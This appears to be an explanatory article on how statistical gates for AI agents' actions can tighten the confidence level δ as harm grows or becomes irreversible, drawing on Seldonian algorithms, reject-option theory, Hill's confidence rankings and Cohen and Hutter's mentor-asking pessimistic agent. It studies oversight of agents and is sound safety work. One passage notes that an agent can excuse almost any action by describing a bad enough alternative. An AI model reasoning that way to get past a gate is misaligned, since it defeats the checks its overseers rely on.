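# Confidence levels that tighten as an AI agent's actions become more harmful or harder to undo

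## What the failure probability δ measures

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands on other machines. Some of these actions do damage when they go wrong, so the people who deploy an agent often add a gate, which checks an action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. Many proposed gates are statistical. They allow an action only when the evidence shows, at a confidence level such as 95% or 99%, that the action is safe enough. Statisticians write that level as 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the probability of being wrong that the designer will accept. Designers usually keep δ fixed, but they can instead make it smaller as the possible harm grows or becomes harder to undo, so that an agent needs stronger evidence to delete a database than to rename a file.

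Suppose an agent working in a company's computer systems can edit a file that has a saved copy, email 10,000 customers, or delete the live database that the business runs on, which has no backup. Each action is worth €50 to the company if it goes well. If it goes wrong, the edit costs €50, the email €20,000 and the deletion €5 million.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Sending the email has some true probability p of doing harm, perhaps because the price in it is out of date. Nobody knows p. The company chooses a harm limit ε (epsilon), the largest probability of harm that an action may have and still go ahead, say 1%. The gate uses evidence, such as the record of past mailings, to either certify that p is at most ε or refuse. The certificate can be wrong, because the past mailings may have been a lucky run, and δ is the permitted probability of that error.

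A recent certificate from control engineering has exactly this form. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, train controllers for simulated walking machines and guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of meeting a scenario in which the controller breaks its specification is at most ε. They set both numbers to 1%, which makes it tempting to treat them as one number. A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose a tester runs one fixed controller through n random scenarios and sees no failure. A controller that really fails 1% of the time survives all n with probability 0.99ⁿ, and this drops below 1% at n = 459. So 459 clean runs are enough for ε = 1% and δ = 1%. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises the requirement to 688 runs; cutting ε to 0.1% instead raises it to 4,603. The first change buys more certainty about the same standard, the second a stricter standard. (The procedure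 that Curcio and colleagues use is more demanding than this sketch and asks for well over 1,000 clean runs in a row.)

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to bound an unknown harm probability p for an agent that must judge each action as it comes. The method can be pictured as a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote can miss a harm that only this member foresees. But the committee's highest estimate of harm cannot be lower than the right member's, so a gate is safe if it rejects any action whose highest estimate exceeds the harm limit ε. δ enters when the gate leaves out members whose theories seem implausible, since the right one may be among them.

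Together, ε and δ limit the overall chance of harm, which is what the company cares about. If the certificate is right, the email does harm with probability at most ε. The certificate is wrong with probability at most δ, and harm might then be certain, so the overall probability of harm is at most ε + δ. With ε at 0.01% and δ at 5%, nearly all of that limit comes from δ, so a company that quotes only ε leaves out most of the possible risk to its customers.

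Some methods don't use the pair. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a single tolerance on expected loss, then limit how far a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) may stray from an old one with a safe record. If harm counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the tolerance caps the average of p over all the data that the method might have drawn. A procedure could therefore meet a tolerance of 1% by producing a harmless policy 99 times in 100 and a policy certain to cause harm the other time. A certificate with δ below 1% would rule that procedure out.

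### The Seldonian guarantee

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned the high-confidence rule into a general framework for machine learning. They call algorithms that obey it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm, a, takes in data D and returns a solution a(D), which might be a classifier or a policy. The user supplies δ and a function g that comes out positive when a solution behaves unacceptably. The algorithm has to satisfy

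Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

or, in words, the learning procedure returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ.

The only random quantity in that formula is the training data D, and a different sample would have led to a different solution. If a team could collect its training data 1,000 times and run the algorithm each time, it should expect no more than about 50 unsafe solutions at δ = 5%. The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure over those repetitions, not to the one solution the team ends up with. That solution is either safe or unsafe, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1, though no one knows which.

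Thomas and colleagues illustrate all three quantities with a classifier that labels tumours benign or malignant. The user will accept it only if the probability of a false negative, a malignant tumour labelled benign, is at most 0.1%. Here p is the classifier's actual false-negative rate, and ε is 0.1%. δ is the chance that the algorithm, because of the training data it happened to receive, returns a classifier that exceeds the limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, makes the same distinction between the probability that a solution causes harm and the probability that an algorithm produces a solution likely to cause it.

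The machinery is simple. In the basic version the algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate and keeps the other 80% for a safety test. (A candidate tested on the records that helped to select it would look better than it is.) The test takes the average harm in the m held-back records and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages:

upper bound = observed average + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

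where b is the range of the harm measure. The candidate goes out only if the bound stays within the limit. Suppose there are 10,000 test records without a single harm in them, and b is 1. At δ = 5% the bound is about 1.2%; at δ = 0.1% it is about 1.9%. With a harm limit of 1.5%, the same candidate with the same record passes the first test and fails the second. This is all that tightening δ does. The action is no safer than before, but the gate wants more proof.

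Because δ is a frequency over datasets, an experimenter can check it by running many trials. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether Brazilian students would earn a grade average above 3.0, ran 250 trials with δ at 5%, and counted how often each method broke a fairness constraint. Only their own algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions of fairness they tested. Some of these algorithms, which they call quasi-Seldonian, replace Hoeffding's conservative margin with a tighter approximate one, such as Student's t-test, so δ holds only approximately. In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, their method never returned a dosing policy that made low blood sugar more common. A conventional algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

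δ limits the probability of an unsafe solution across all runs, including those in which a Seldonian algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. If 900 of 1,000 runs at δ = 5% return no solution, the guarantee still allows 50 unsafe solutions, which is half of the 100 returned. An agent that seldom acts can therefore be unsafe in a far larger share of the actions it takes than δ.

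### Confidence as a share of belief

For a Bayesian, 1 − δ is instead the minimum probability that the agent must assign to p being at most ε before it allows the email. The agent starts with a prior, a set of weights over possible models of the world, and updates the weights as data arrive. The probability is the share of the total weight held by models in which p is at most ε. It applies to this particular email, given the data the agent has seen, which is probably what the person responsible for the agent wanted to know.

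Thomas and colleagues considered a rule of this type and rejected it, mainly because of selection. If an algorithm searches through many candidates, and each unsafe one has a chance δ of looking safe by luck, the probability that it returns an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of candidates. With 30 candidates and δ = 1%, that is 30%. The objection is sound for the measures of belief they had in mind, which came from likelihoods or from confidence bounds on each candidate separately. It is weaker against a full Bayesian calculation, where the stated belief is correct on average whichever candidate the search picks. But this depends on the prior being right, which no test on the data alone can establish.

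A single result can also use both readings. Bengio and colleagues compute their bound on harm from Bayesian weights, but their δ is a frequency over the histories the true theory could generate. Their proof also requires the prior to give the true theory some weight. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that guards against enough world-models to cover a share β of its belief (at β = 0.95 they call it "95% pessimistic"). Their δ is the separate probability that their safety result fails.

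The choice of reading matters when the agent can delete a database only once. The frequency guarantee covers a long series of gates and datasets, of which this deletion is just one. The Bayesian figure applies to this particular deletion, but it is only as reliable as its prior.

### When no action passes

Setting δ to zero would prevent wrong certificates, but only by stopping the agent altogether. *AI Safety*, a web page from the University of Massachusetts group behind the Seldonian work, explains to general readers that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act. Even with δ above zero, the gate will sometimes refuse every option because there is too little data or the limit is strict, and the designer has to decide what happens then.

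When no option passes, the agent can do nothing or carry on as before. Thomas and colleagues recommend falling back on the existing mechanism, such as the initial dosing policy in the insulin case. They concede that this suits only applications in which "no solution" is harmless. They also point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the guarantee, so meeting δ doesn't show that a system is useful. In the experiments by Bengio and colleagues, an episode ends if the gate rejects every action.

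Another option is to gather more evidence. The insulin algorithm kept the initial policy until it had enough daily records to justify a change, which took one to five months of simulated data. In the work of Curcio and colleagues, when a controller fails the check, the scenarios in which it failed go into the next round of training, and this repeats until a controller passes or the computing budget runs out. The company's agent might send its email to twenty employees first and see how they respond.

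The agent can also ask a mentor, which in Cohen and Hutter's work is either a human or a policy with an established safety record. The mentor chooses the action whenever it seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst-case plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that, over time, the probability of asking falls towards zero and the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's, though their proof concerns an idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

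### Why a single δ looks wrong

UMass advises users to set the permitted probability of failure to suit the application, which is sensible for a tumour classifier. But the company's agent may edit a file, write to customers and delete a database within the same hour, and these actions differ in ways that need separate terms.

Severity is how large the harm is if it occurs. Stakes are how much is lost if the action goes wrong, compared with not taking it. Severe harm usually means high stakes, but if the database sat on a disk certain to fail tomorrow, its loss would be just as severe while the stakes of deleting it today would be small. In the example, inaction costs only the missed €50, so the losses given serve as both severity and stakes. Reversibility is how far, at what cost and by whom the effects of an action can be undone. It is a matter of degree. If an outside contractor held a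 copy of the database and charged €30,000 to restore it, the deletion would be reversible, but not cheaply and not by the agent.

Suppose the gate uses δ = 1% for every action. The last column of the table shows the expected loss from wrong certificates, assuming the worst case, in which 1% of certificates fail and each failure leads to the loss.

| Action | Gain if it goes well | Loss if it goes wrong | Who can undo it | Expected loss at δ = 1% |
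|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with a saved copy | €50 | €50 | The agent, in moments | €0.50 |
| Email 10,000 customers | €50 | €20,000 | Company staff, in part, with a correction | €200 |
| Delete a database with no backup | €50 | €5 million | Nobody | €50,000 |

A 1% failure rate hardly matters for the edit, but it could cost up to four times what the action can earn for the email, and up to a thousand times for the deletion. These are upper bounds, because a false certificate means only that p is above ε, perhaps by very little. A stricter harm limit does not lower them. Even if the company set ε to zero for the deletion, the €50,000 would remain, because it comes entirely from the cases in which the certificate is false. Only a smaller δ reduces it. But if the agent applied a δ small enough for the deletion to every action, it would ask a person for permission to correct a spelling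 mistake in a file that it could restore by itself. The natural remedy is a δ schedule, a rule that assigns a value of δ to each level of stakes. Losses like those in the table are enough to calculate one.

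## Deriving δ from the losses at stake

An action with harm probability p earns its benefit B with probability 1 − p and costs its loss H with probability p, counting both from what would have happened without it. It pays on average as long as (1 − p)B is at least pH. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

act only if p ≤ B / (B + H)

B is €50 for all three of the company's actions, so the limit varies only with H. The file edit breaks even at p = 0.5, the email at about 0.0025 (one failure in 400 mailings), and the deletion at about 0.00001 (one in 100,000). These limits do not yet account for uncertainty about p. Even an agent that knew p exactly would have to hold the deletion to a standard 50,000 times stricter than the edit.

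Engineers reached the same rule while working on machines that read characters. A machine that can't make out a smudged digit can guess, or reject the digit and leave it to a person. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting and how errors trade off against rejections. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates that threshold to a ratio: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being right. For the email, being right costs −€50 (a gain), rejecting costs nothing and an error costs €20,000, so the ratio is 50/20,050, which is the break-even value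 again. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting.

*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) concludes from Chow that the threshold is an economic quantity, so a system whose threshold cannot move as the stakes rise is badly designed. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between an AI agent and its tools that can move the threshold. One of its rules multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated consequence, and lets an action run unsupervised only if the product stays under a fixed number. The permitted probability of failure is therefore inversely proportional to the consequence, as B/(B + H) roughly is to H when H is much larger than B.

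### Why ε and δ must shrink together

The agent doesn't know p, so it can't apply the break-even rule directly, but it has a certificate that limits the overall probability of harm to ε + δ. On the Bayesian reading of δ, this bound holds for each action that passes the gate. On the frequency reading, it holds for each action the agent proposes, so if the gate passes only one proposal in ten, the bound for those that pass is ε + 10δ.

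To be sure that an action pays on average, the company needs ε + δ to be no larger than B/(B + H), even on the more favourable reading, which limits both numbers. For the email with ε at 1%, cutting δ from 5% to 0.01% lowers the bound from 6% to 1.01%. Further cuts achieve almost nothing, because the sum cannot fall below 1%, which is four times the break-even value. For the deletion, correct certificates at ε = 1% would still permit an expected loss of €50,000. Tightening only the confidence level therefore makes a designer more certain that an action meets a risk limit, but leaves that limit far too loose.

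If the agent's evidence is a run of past cases without harm, it should give most of the break-even probability to ε and the rest to δ. The number of harmless cases it needs is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so halving ε doubles that number, while halving δ adds only a little. For the email, the division that needs the fewest cases is about 0.22% for ε and 0.03% for δ, which requires about 3,700 harmless mailings. An even split would require about 5,300. For the deletion, even the best division requires about 1.5 million harmless deletions.

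Zhang and colleagues found in a simulation that a strict ε was hard to certify. They used a Hoeffding margin, like the one in the Seldonian safety test, to limit the average harm of unsupervised actions on a scale from 0 to 1, with δ set to 10%. With 40,000 calibration records, the lowest limit they could certify was 1.4%, although the true average for the actions they certified was about 0.35%. The margin accounted for about one percentage point of that limit. By their formula, cutting δ a hundredfold would have widened the margin by only a little over a third.

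### A schedule from the price of evidence

A company would investigate the particular database rather than carry out a million deletions to learn whether one more is allowed. The agent can search the code for references to the database, read its access log and ask the team that set it up. Suppose that deleting the database is certain to do damage if some program still uses it and harmless otherwise, so ε is not needed. Then δ is the probability that the agent concludes "unused" when the database is in use.

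If the checks are independent and each cuts the remaining chance of error by the same factor, the cost of reaching δ is c·ln(1/δ), where c depends on the price of a check and how much it reduces the chance of error. For example, if each check costs €4.60 and cuts the chance of error tenfold, c is €2. The same logarithm appears in many statistical testing problems. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) notes that the number of samples typically grows in proportion to log(1/δ).

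The company wants to keep down the sum of two costs, the expected loss from a mistake and the bill for evidence:

δH + c·ln(1/δ)

Lowering δ by a small amount saves H for each unit and costs c/δ. The sum is smallest where these are equal, which gives the schedule

δ = c/H

Doubling the harm halves δ and adds c·ln 2 to the cost of evidence, which is €1.39 when c is €2. With that c, δ is 4% for the edit, 0.01% for the email and 0.00004% for the deletion, if the first two are also treated as yes-or-no questions. The expected loss from mistakes is then €2 in each case, whereas a fixed δ of 1% allowed up to €50,000 for the deletion. The evidence costs about €6 for the edit, €18 for the email and €29 for the deletion, so spending on checks rises less than fivefold when the loss at stake is 100,000 times larger.

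The result has a long history in sequential testing, where an investigator decides after each observation whether to continue. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) assign a cost of one unit to each observation and L units to a wrong conclusion. Both of the policies they analyse stop once the probability of the favoured hypothesis reaches 1 − 1/L, and the total cost grows in proportion to log L. If costs are measured in euros, L is H divided by the price of one observation, so the permitted error is again the price of evidence divided by the harm. Intuitively, the investigator should decide once the expected loss from deciding now is less than the price of one more observation. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) equates the same problem, for large L, with an error limit of 1/(L log L). This limit is somewhat stricter,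 but for the deletion it would add only five or six euros to the total cost.

Qian derives the same scaling for a specialised AI system that hands over tasks outside its competence. If the system misses a fixed share of the fatal tasks, its losses eventually exceed its gains as the severity L rises. For gains to stay above losses, the miss rate must fall like 1/L, and the resources needed to run the detector then grow only like log L. If the detector has to learn from data, however, training it takes a number of labelled disasters proportional to L, and a well-run system stops producing these examples.

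The benefit B determines whether the action is worth taking at all, though it doesn't appear in δ = c/H. B has to cover the cost of the evidence and the remaining risk, which together come to roughly c(1 + ln(H/c)). This condition gives an absurd answer when H is very large. With the figures above, the company should be willing to risk a loss of €50 billion for a gain of €50, because the checks would still cost slightly less than the gain. The error comes from the logarithmic term, which is valid only if the twentieth check is as independent as the first and no mistake is common to all of them. That stops being believable long before δ gets that small.

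### Steps and steeper slopes

A company may prefer a table with a few classes of action to a formula, because staff can read and audit it. But each class then has a single δ for a range of losses. For example, a class might cover losses from €1,000 to €100,000, with c still at €2. If the company sets δ for the largest loss, an action with €1,000 at stake undergoes more checks than it needs and costs about €7 too much. If the company sets δ for the smallest loss, an action with €100,000 at stake costs about €190 too much. Each class should therefore use the δ that suits its largest loss.

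Steps also create a statistical problem when the agent looks at the evidence before it chooses among the classes. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, works through a case in which a health authority tests a vaccine and may then vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, these choices lose 20, 100 and 500 times the expected loss that the authority is willing to bear. Dividing that tolerance by each loss gives error levels of 5%, 1% and 0.2%, a schedule of exactly the c/H type. Each level is correct on its own. But the authority takes the most drastic action that the data permit, and if the vaccine is useless its expected loss comes to

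4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6

times what it meant to tolerate. If other people decide which action to put on the table after seeing the results, the figure in a similar example is 3, and it can grow without limit as the number of possible actions rises.

An agent that runs one test and then picks the boldest action the result allows has the same problem. It can avoid this by fixing the action and its stakes before looking at the data. Grünwald suggests instead measuring evidence with an e-value, a nonnegative number S that averages at most 1 if the vaccine is useless. The authority takes an action only if the action's loss is at most S times the tolerance. The authority's expected loss then can't exceed the tolerance, no matter which actions are on the menu or who put them there. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) point out in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that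 this guarantee limits expected loss and no longer the probability of an error. Suitable e-values also don't exist yet for many problems that older methods can handle.

Some limits fall faster than 1/H. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a Dutch nuclear rule that caps the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 10⁻⁵/N², so doubling the deaths cuts the permitted probability to a quarter. This rule limits the harm itself, as ε does, but a company can give δ the same slope by counting each loss in proportion to its square. It has reason to if a loss of €5 million would bankrupt it, because a bankrupt company can't earn the money back on later actions. The table compares the two slopes, with the squared version scaled so that the edit keeps its δ of 4%.

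| Action | Break-even p | δ = c/H | Cost of evidence | δ with squared losses | Cost of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 50% | 4% | €6 | 4% | €6 |
| Email customers | 0.25% | 0.01% | €18 | 0.000025% | €30 |
| Delete the database | 0.001% | 0.00004% | €29 | 4 in a trillion | €52 |

With squared losses, the checks for the deletion cost more than the €50 it earns, so the agent should leave the database alone.

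Regulators often set a ceiling on risk and weigh the costs of reducing it further. Koessler and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between that limit and a lower one, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An agent's designer could copy this by treating the break-even value as the ceiling and using c/H to decide how many further checks are worth running.

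### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The idea that stakes should set the standard of proof has a well-known source in the philosophy of science, Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concludes that value judgments are part of the scientific method, and that a scientist who makes them without noticing leaves part of that method uncontrolled.

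He applies this to the confidence levels that statisticians customarily use. He notes that 5%, 1% and 0.3% come from habit and have no rigid theoretical justification. By the same reasoning, a designer who sets δ = 5% for all of an agent's actions has judged the relative importance of spelling mistakes and lost databases, probably without meaning to.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts that the required confidence varies with the stakes and uses this to argue against Rudner's premise. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children and a vet to pet monkeys. A mistake would be far worse for the children, so the same evidence may be good enough for the vet but too weak for the doctor. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would then be wrong for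 one of them. Applying the strictest standard everywhere doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less serious use. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report a probability and let each user apply their own threshold, or make a separate decision for each use.

For an agent, the dispute is about where to put the threshold. The gate decides on one action at a time, so both philosophers would require more evidence for the deletion than for the edit. They disagree about the component that supplies the gate with facts. Suppose this component checks whether a server is only a test machine, finds this 95% likely and stores "test machine: yes". That may be good enough for an edit. But when the agent reads the same note an hour later, before a deletion, it can't see that the probability was 95%. Jeffrey would advise storing the probability.

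Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95%, and so must already have decided that the evidence for that number was good enough. Jeffrey replies that scientists need not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities, but he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admits that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses, that it would be hard to use in practice, and that physics books print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but strengthens it and defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

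### Whether a Bayesian agent needs δ

Jeffrey's position leads to an objection to using a δ schedule at all. An agent with a probability of harm for each action can compare it with B/(B + H) and act or refuse, so it doesn't need a confidence level. A gate with a separate δ can even make it worse off. For example, suppose the agent could send two emails, each with an expected gain of €9.90. The first is known to do harm with probability 0.2%. The second is harmless unless the price list behind it is corrupt, which has probability 0.2% and would make harm certain. With ε at 0.2% and δ at 0.04%, the gate passes the first and refuses the second, because the chance that the second email's p exceeds ε is five times δ. If the agent's probabilities are right, the refusal loses an expected €9.90 with no compensating benefit.

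The objection is correct if the machine knows the probabilities exactly. Chow's rule is optimal only under that condition, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data.

How much the errors matter depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent puts the probability of harm from deletions like this one at 0.001%, which is the break-even point, and the company has a record of 10,000 similar deletions without harm. If the true probability were ten times higher, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no harm in 10,000 deletions. The company therefore can't use the record to distinguish an agent with good probabilities from one whose deletions lose money. For the edit, which breaks even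 at 50%, a few dozen cases would be enough. The agent's probabilities are thus least tested where the break-even rule requires the most precision, and this is the best argument for a δ that tightens with the loss.

A thorough Bayesian would answer that the agent should average over its doubts about its own probabilities. In principle, that again removes the need for δ. But the average depends on a prior over the agent's own mistakes, which nobody has tested, and Rudner's objection applies to that prior as much as to the other numbers. According to Chugg and colleagues, Bayesian methods handle changing losses without extra adjustment, but they can't limit the probability of a false positive without relying on a prior.

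Jeffrey left some room for extra caution. He found the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case risk, too cautious as a general policy. But he thought a person would sometimes do well to follow it, and said that an account of when was still missing. A δ schedule is a partial answer, since it makes the agent more cautious as the possible loss grows.

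### When refusing does harm

So far a refusal has cost the company only a missed €50. But the email might warn customers that a product can catch fire. Let D be the cost of not acting, and count B and H from the present state of affairs. Acting is then better than refusing as long as

p ≤ (B + D) / (B + H)

If not sending the email would cost €10,000, the break-even probability for sending it rises from 0.25% to just over 50%. The formula is the same, with the benefit and the loss measured relative to the outcome of refusing.

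This change barely affects the δ schedule. Measured against silence, a failed email now loses €10,000 instead of €20,000, so c/H only doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%. The change matters more when the agent runs out of checks before it reaches that level. It should refuse to send the email if nothing would be lost by silence, but if customers are at risk, it should send the warning even if it estimates a 10% chance of a mistake. In that case, a gate that blocks any action without a certificate would cause more harm than sending the warning.

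Asking a person also costs money. In Qian's model, the system can always escalate a task at a fixed cost, which caps its losses, so the question is whether it can do better than escalating everything. Suppose that asking about an ordinary email costs €30 of staff time and that the person always knows whether it is safe to send. The company then still earns its €50 from every harmless email, so the agent should send one without asking only if the expected loss, p × €20,000, is below €30. This requires p to be below 0.15%, a stricter limit than the 0.25% that applies when the only alternative is to drop the email.

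All these figures depend on what the agent assumes will happen if it doesn't act. Suppose a server will run out of space at midnight and stop taking orders, at a cost of €2 million, and the agent could prevent this by deleting the database. If nobody else will step in, the break-even probability for the deletion is about 40%. If an engineer will add storage at ten, it falls back to 0.001%. Waiting until ten would keep both options open, but the agent can only see that if it knows about the engineer. The designer therefore needs to state the default in advance. Otherwise an agent, or a person in a hurry, can justify almost any action by describing a bad enough alternative.

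Koessler and colleagues find the same difficulty at the scale of whole AI systems. They think limits on risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, should usually apply to the increase a system causes, but they note that the baseline for measuring this increase is unclear. It could be a world without current AI systems or one that includes them. If it also includes the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company can use the recklessness it expects from others to excuse its own.

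## Considering more pessimistic models when stakes are high

So far the agent has met a stricter δ by collecting more evidence. Sometimes it can't, because the action has no precedent or the decision is due within the hour. It can still be more careful by taking seriously possibilities that it would ignore if less were at stake. For example, an agent can assume the access log is accurate when it edits a file, but before it deletes a database, it can consider what would happen if the log were wrong.

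### The governor's two projects

Economists have studied rules of this type for people who must act on probabilities they don't fully trust. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) begins with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near fields of maize. The factory's fumes would damage the crop if they reached it. Meteorologists disagree somewhat about how likely that is, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 fairly represents their views, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and the next proposal for the same land is to grow genetically modified (GM) maize, whose pollen could reach the ordinary maize and cross with it. The probability is the same because it depends on the same weather, but the governor judges both the benefits and the possible harm to be a thousand times larger.

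If one project has a positive expected value, the other must too, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand can't turn a positive total into a negative one. Yet the governor hesitates over the GM maize. He was willing to rely on the estimate when the worst outcome was a few poor harvests, but he isn't sure enough of it to risk GM genes spreading into the ordinary crop. Hill considers this reasonable and proposes the principle that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role in the decision. By the same principle, an investor can put money into a controversial new vaccine and still refuse to let his daughter take it.

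To apply the principle, the decision maker first arranges probability distributions in nested sets, which Hill calls a confidence ranking. The smallest set may contain only the best estimate, and larger sets add less plausible distributions. The decision maker holds a judgement at a given level of confidence if it is true under every distribution in the corresponding set. The sets can come from data, as in Hill's example of a reactor component whose failure probability has a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.0005 and a 99% interval from 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer can be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002, because only the first judgement is true throughout the wider interval.

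Next, the decision maker needs a function that assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. Hill calls this function the cautiousness coefficient. He suggests using 90% intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is. He also mentions 99.9% for a nuclear installation and 95% for a smelting plant that uses similar technology but would fail less seriously. In his main version, the stakes of an option depend on its worst possible outcome, though he lists several alternatives.

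Finally, the decision maker works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the assigned set, and scores the option by the lowest result:

score of f = minimum, over all p in D(stakes of f), of the expected utility of f under p

Here f is the option and D is the cautiousness coefficient. The option with the highest score is chosen. For the reactor component, the engineer would assume a failure probability of 0.0005 at the 95% level and 0.00065 at the 99% level.

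Hill also restates the governor's problem as two bets on an urn that holds a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, who haven't counted, estimate that no more than ten are red.

| Bet | If the ball is blue | If the ball is red | Expected value with 10 red balls | Expected value with 10,000 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
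| Small (the factory) | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large (the GM maize) | +$10 million | −$1 billion | about +$9.99 million | −$100,000 |

If the governor trusts his advisers for the small bet, the worst case is ten red balls, so he accepts. For the large bet, he relies only on what he knows for certain. The worst case is then 10,000 red balls, so he declines.

### The axiom that Hill weakens

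Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published the standard model of choosing by the worst case in a set of distributions in 1989. In their model, the set is the same for every decision, and preferences obey an axiom called C-independence. If a person values money in proportion to its amount, the axiom implies that their preference between two options stays the same when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or the same amount is added to each. Anyone who declines the large bet must therefore decline the small one too. The governor violates this rule by declining the large bet and accepting the small one.

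Hill replaces C-independence with a weaker axiom, S-independence, where the S stands for stakes. Suppose a person can either accept a sure loss of $250 or take a gamble that loses $1,000 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. A second choice is a twentieth of the size, with a sure loss of $12.50 or a gamble that loses $50 if the same event occurs. Under both axioms, a person who takes the large gamble must also take the small one. Under C-independence, a person who pays $250 to avoid the large gamble must also pay $12.50 to avoid the small one, but Hill drops this requirement. Under S-independence, raising the stakes can make a gamble less attractive relative to a sure amount, but never more attractive.

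He adjusts two other standard axioms so that they compare options at equal stakes. He then proves that a person's choices satisfy the full list of axioms exactly when his rule can reproduce those choices from a utility function, a confidence ranking and a cautiousness coefficient. If C-independence is restored, the rule reduces to the 1989 model, which uses a single fixed set.

The proof also separates what a person believes from how cautious they are. If two people have the same confidence ranking, the more cautious one uses a set at least as large as the other's at every level of stakes. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, therefore proposes that experts supply the ranking and policy makers choose the cautiousness coefficient. In the company's case, the engineers who build the agent's models would rank them by plausibility, and management would decide how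 far down the ranking the agent must look before a deletion. Jeffrey wanted a similar division of labour between scientists and the people who use their results, but with a single probability instead of nested ranges.

Some experts already report in this form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes the United Nations climate panel on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that the figure is likely to lie between 2.5 and 4°C, and medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

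Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops a version in which a person has no definite preference when their confidence falls short of what the stakes require. They prefer one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. If neither option is, the person needs some other way to choose, and an AI agent in that position could ask a human.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

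At each step, Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its models of the world by weight, or how strongly it believes each one, and takes models from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, its pessimism level. These models form its ambiguity set, the models it still considers plausible enough to guard against. For every possible plan, the agent finds the model in the set that predicts the least long-run reward. It prefers the plan with the highest worst-case reward.

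The agent decides whether to hand over to its mentor by randomly drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor's behaviour, each with probability proportional to its current belief in that model. It hands over if the value the mentor would achieve in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also hands over when its worst-case value is zero, meaning that for every plan, at least one model in the set predicts no further reward.

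Their main safety theorem is that, for any event that has never happened, an agent with a high enough β will probably not be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it.

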